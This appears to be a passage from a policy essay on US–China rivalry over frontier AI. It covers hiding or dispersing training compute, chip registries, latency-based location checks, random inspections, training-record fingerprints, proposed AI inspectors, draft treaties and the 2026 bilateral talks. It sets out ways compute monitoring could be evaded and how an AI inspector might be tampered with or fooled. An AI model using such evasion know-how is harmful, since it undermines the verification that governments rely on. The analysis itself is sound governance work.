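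Dispersal might also make a rival less sure of what it was watching. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that governments can easily detect compute in a few large data centres, and that training over scattered machines could make detection harder. How much harder depends on the size of the sites. Twenty-three campuses of at least 300 MW, joined by thousands of kilometres of new fibre, would be almost as visible as one huge campus, but thousands of small sites on the public internet would be much harder to track.

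Epoch AI thinks training over the public internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The compute used by such projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training, but it started from almost nothing. To catch up, the projects would have to keep growing at that rate for about five and a half years and attract far more machines than any volunteer network has so far. For now, a state that wants to spread frontier training across many sites still has to build large sites.

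## Could verification reduce the incentive to attack?

Protection and dispersal make an attack less likely to succeed, while verification could in principle reduce the fear that leads a state to consider attacking. But the most important verification tools do not exist yet. As of late 2026, a government can find a rival's large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but it has no tested way to learn what those chips are computing. The United States and China have not publicly addressed this problem in their talks.

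A worried state would want to know where its rival's chips are, how many there are, and whether they are training a system it regards as a threat. The table lists the main tools for checking this, starting with those that locate and count chips.

| Tool | What it can establish | How it could fail | What it exposes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power monitoring | Location and rough size of large sites | Small or underground sites | Little that a rival can't already see | In use |
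| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who has them | Smuggling, false records, older chips | Customers and purchases | Partial sales and export records |
| Location checks | Roughly where a registered chip is | A stolen digital key, or a chip kept offline | The chip's location | Early, optional software |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Layout, equipment and security | Only proposed between rivals |
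| Records of computing work | Whether declared chips did the declared work | Forged records, undeclared chips | Code, data and models, unless shielded | Research |
| AI inspector | Whether the work broke an agreed rule | Tampering or error | Ideally only a verdict | Only proposed |

### Finding the sites and counting the chips

Satellites can miss sites under 100 MW, and a group of these could have computing power comparable to a large campus. Oracle's campus in Abilene holds about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Ten 50 MW sites with the same chips would hold about 620,000, three quarters as many as New Carlisle.

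Electricity readings could show how much computing a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a pattern. But batteries can smooth out the pattern, and companies have an innocent reason to install them, because sudden swings strain the grid. A foreign government would also need the host's permission to see detailed readings, or have to steal them.

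A chip registry would track each accelerator from the factory to the scrapyard, which is more feasible because few factories make the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and verifying that owners have retired obsolete chips. These measures are meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records could support an agreement between great powers.

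The registry would start with a gap, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already taken into China. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is larger than what any single campus holds. The gap would matter less over time. If the registry covered every new chip and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips that predate the registry would make up only 16 percent of the total after two years. China would also have to open its own chipmakers' records, which it has shown no sign of doing.

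A location check can test whether a registered chip is where its owner claims:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is within 600 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. Replies to several servers narrow the area. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

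*Superintelligence Strategy* calls adding location checks to existing chips a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear criteria for success. It calls adapting verification to changes in AI a "wicked" problem, which has no final solution. Events since then support the distinction. In 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Earlier that year, in July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. Chinese officials might suspect an American location check of being a spying tool even if it works as intended, so both countries would probably have to examine the design before either trusted it.

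### Inspecting the machines

Inspectors don't have to open every rack. If a share f of the racks at a site break the rules and inspectors open n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A gigawatt campus may have about 10,000 racks. If 1 percent of them held undeclared chips, inspectors who opened 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

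Nuclear inspectors do comparable work, but their example is less encouraging than it used to be. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never let American inspectors check its nuclear weapons.

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. They would also learn a lot unrelated to an agreement, such as how the owner cools and connects its machines and where its guards stand. Chemical weapons inspectors deal with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets the host cover sensitive equipment as long as it can show compliance in some other way.

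### Checking what the chips computed

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to check a developer's account of its training in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the model changes but does not reveal the model.
2. The developer keeps a full record of its training, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model.
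3. Inspectors choose fingerprints at random and ask the developer which part of the record produced each one.
4. They rerun some of those parts on a trusted computer and compare the results.

The formula for racks also applies to fingerprints. If a developer used 5 percent of its declared chips for a secret training run, a random sample of 60 fingerprints would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from that run. The developer would then have to explain why that fingerprint did not match its records.

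The same training step can give slightly different results on two machines because of rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which leaves some opportunity to cheat. Rerunning the step also requires the developer's model, code and data. Both governments would have to trust the computer that does the rerun, and neither would want the other to have built it. No frontier developer is known to have submitted to such a check by a foreign government.

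Deciding which computing work an agreement should restrict is also becoming harder, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning resembles that used to serve customers. MIRI's essay on MAIM adds that developers can greatly extend a model's abilities after the main training run, in ways they do not fully foresee. An accurate record of that run would therefore not prove that the finished system was harmless.

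Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run a finished model but many groups could not train one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But training methods that need little communication between sites, described earlier, would make such a limit easier to evade.

The most speculative tool is an AI inspector. The two governments would agree on a rule and on an AI system to apply it, then run the system on an isolated computer at the data centre. It would read the code and records, report whether the site had complied, and then be erased. Because it would be erased, it could be allowed to search much more thoroughly than a human inspector, who would remember any trade secrets. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector or learned how to fool it. A report that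 gave only the result would also be poor evidence in a dispute. A government that bombed a data centre because an AI had reported a violation would struggle to persuade its allies if it couldn't say what the violation was.

### Easier to inspect, easier to destroy

An agreement that concentrated chips at a few declared sites would make inspection cheaper, but it would also make the chips easier to attack. Spreading a project over 100 sites instead of ten would make it harder to destroy but require roughly ten times as many inspection teams. Remote monitoring could reduce the number of inspection visits, although someone would still have to check the monitoring equipment.

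Foreign inspectors living at a site might give it some protection, since their own government would be reluctant to bomb them. That government could withdraw them first, but a sudden withdrawal would warn the host.

Inspections would also reveal to a rival which buildings matter most, which satellite images can't show reliably. This raises the attacker's chance of success (q in the strike condition). Suppose it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while an attack still causes a two-year delay (D) and costs 12 in total. At 0.8, an attack stops being worthwhile when the value of a year's delay (v) falls below 7.5. At 0.9, v has to fall below 6.7. To reduce the incentive to attack, inspections must therefore reassure the rival enough to offset what they reveal. Governments can reveal less by sharing chip counts and records instead of floor plans, but they can't hide everything, because inspectors need to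 know where the chips are to check them.

Verification would also become harder as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous system today would take a million H100-equivalents. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 37,000 would be enough after three years. With chips like those at Abilene, they would need about 30 MW, so a hidden site could be quite small. An agreement would have to keep lowering the amount of compute it allowed outside inspected sites, or restrict research into better algorithms. A restriction on research would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because new algorithms, unlike chips, do not require a factory. Limits on large experiments would probably slow the research somewhat.

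### What an agreement could contain

MIRI has the most ambitious plans. Barnett and Scher want governments first to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. A worldwide halt would follow and last until researchers could justify resuming, which might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. They judge the risk of war to be low under a halt and high under mutual sabotage, but a halt could be much more dangerous if one side suspected the other of breaking it. Barnett and Scher also say that researchers still need to work out how to monitor chips that governments already know about.

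MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about 1/500 of the compute Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so an occasional hidden pair of servers would do little harm. But the participants who trained Covenant-72B over the internet used about half the compute needed to reach that threshold. Inspectors would have to worry about people combining many small groups of chips, as well as about secret campuses.

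These plans would not eliminate attacks either. According to MIRI's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a moratorium in *Time* magazine in 2023 and wrote that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft treaty keeps a version of this threat. A state that complied would be safer than it is now, provided the evidence used against suspected cheats was accurate.

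*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a less ambitious proposal, which is to give rivals some view into each other's data centres. It compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which was signed in 1992, took effect in 2002, and let its members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Flights over data centres would add little, because commercial satellites can now take pictures about as sharp as those the treaty allowed. The treaty's rules on cooperation were more useful. The observed country could put its own staff on the aircraft, and every member could obtain the same images, so governments argued less about what the evidence was. Such arrangements can also break down. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

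A pact not to attack listed sites would require the least of its members. India and Pakistan signed one covering each other's nuclear installations in December 1988. They have exchanged lists of the sites, with coordinates, every 1 January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after a brief armed conflict. Neither country inspects the other's sites, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

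The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest AI data centres in the same way and promise not to attack them by force or cyber means. The lists would reveal little, since each country can already see the other's large campuses. They would make the red line around the data centres clearer, and an attacker could no longer claim to have mistaken a listed site for something else. Mazarr's proposal for a mutual promise, discussed earlier, could take this form.

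But India and Pakistan had a reason for restraint that does not apply to AI. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across their shared border, a risk that bombing a data centre does not carry. A promise would also do little to calm a government that believed a listed site was about to produce a superintelligence. The pact could withdraw protection from any site that broke an agreed limit, but then a state planning an attack would have an incentive to allege a violation. Settling such claims would require inspections, which the pact might make easier to accept by reducing the danger of revealing to a rival where sites are. Barnett and Scher similarly ask whether credible promises of non-aggression could help states move from mutual sabotage to a verified agreement. They also mention sharing the benefits of AI, which would give a country that held back something to lose by cheating.

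### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024 but announced no agreement. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins", 2026).

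Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American text refers to "super intelligence", which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes as Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text says AI. Neither wording shows that the two countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence in the sense used here.

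Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

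Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Monitoring it would be even harder than checking a data centre, because outsiders would need to see how military commanders use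 their software.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Neither government would learn from the announced measures where the other's chips are, how many it has or what it is training with them. The incident channel could still help if a campus failed suspiciously during a crisis, because its owner's government could ask the other side about the failure before deciding how to respond. A denial would prove nothing, but the conversation could allow time for an investigation.

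American export policy may make verification harder to negotiate. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reported. Enforcing such rules requires cloud companies to know who is renting their machines, and a registry would need the same information. But China has little reason to help improve records that the United States uses to deny it chips. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, so a treaty like MIRI's is unlikely soon.

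### What a clean report would be worth

The strike condition shows how inspections might change a decision to attack. Suppose a year's delay is worth 20 to a state if its rival has a dangerous project and nothing otherwise. If the state thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such a project, it values a year's delay at 10, as in the earlier examples. With q at 0.8, D at two years and costs of 12, an attack brings a net gain of 4.

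Suppose that inspectors catch a dangerous project 80 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless one 5 percent of the time. The table gives the net gain from attacking after each inspection result, for this state and for a calmer one that initially sees a 30 percent chance that the project is dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

| What the state learns | Starts at 50% | Starts at 30% |
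|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no inspection | 4 | −2.4 |
| Inspectors find no breach | −6.4 | −9.4 |
| Inspectors report a breach | 18.1 | 15.9 |

A clean report removes the more frightened state's reason to attack. It lowers the state's estimate of the chance that the project is dangerous from 50 to 17 percent, and the value of a year's delay from 10 to 3.5. If inspectors caught only 30 percent of dangerous projects, the state would still put the chance at 42 percent after a clean report and would gain 1.6 by attacking. Inspectors in this example have to catch at least 43 percent of dangerous projects for a clean report to prevent an attack.

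The calmer state would not have attacked without an inspection, but a reported breach would give it a reason to. It would receive such a report 27.5 percent of the time, and about one report in eight would be false. A supporter of MAIM might accept this, since most of the resulting attacks would hit dangerous projects, but anyone more worried about nuclear war than about the projects would have good reason not to. The rival might also cheat less often if it expected to be caught. There would then be fewer breaches, but a larger share of the reports would be false.

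A government that received a report of a breach could demand an explanation or a second inspection before it considered force, but an AI agreement might not give it much time to do so. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Under an AI agreement, a country that expelled inspectors from its data centres would still have every chip in place and could start a training run the same day, perhaps finishing within months. Keeping some chips switched off in sealed storage would give a rival longer warning, but by Epoch AI's price estimates, each gigawatt in storage would leave about $26 billion of servers and networking equipment idle.
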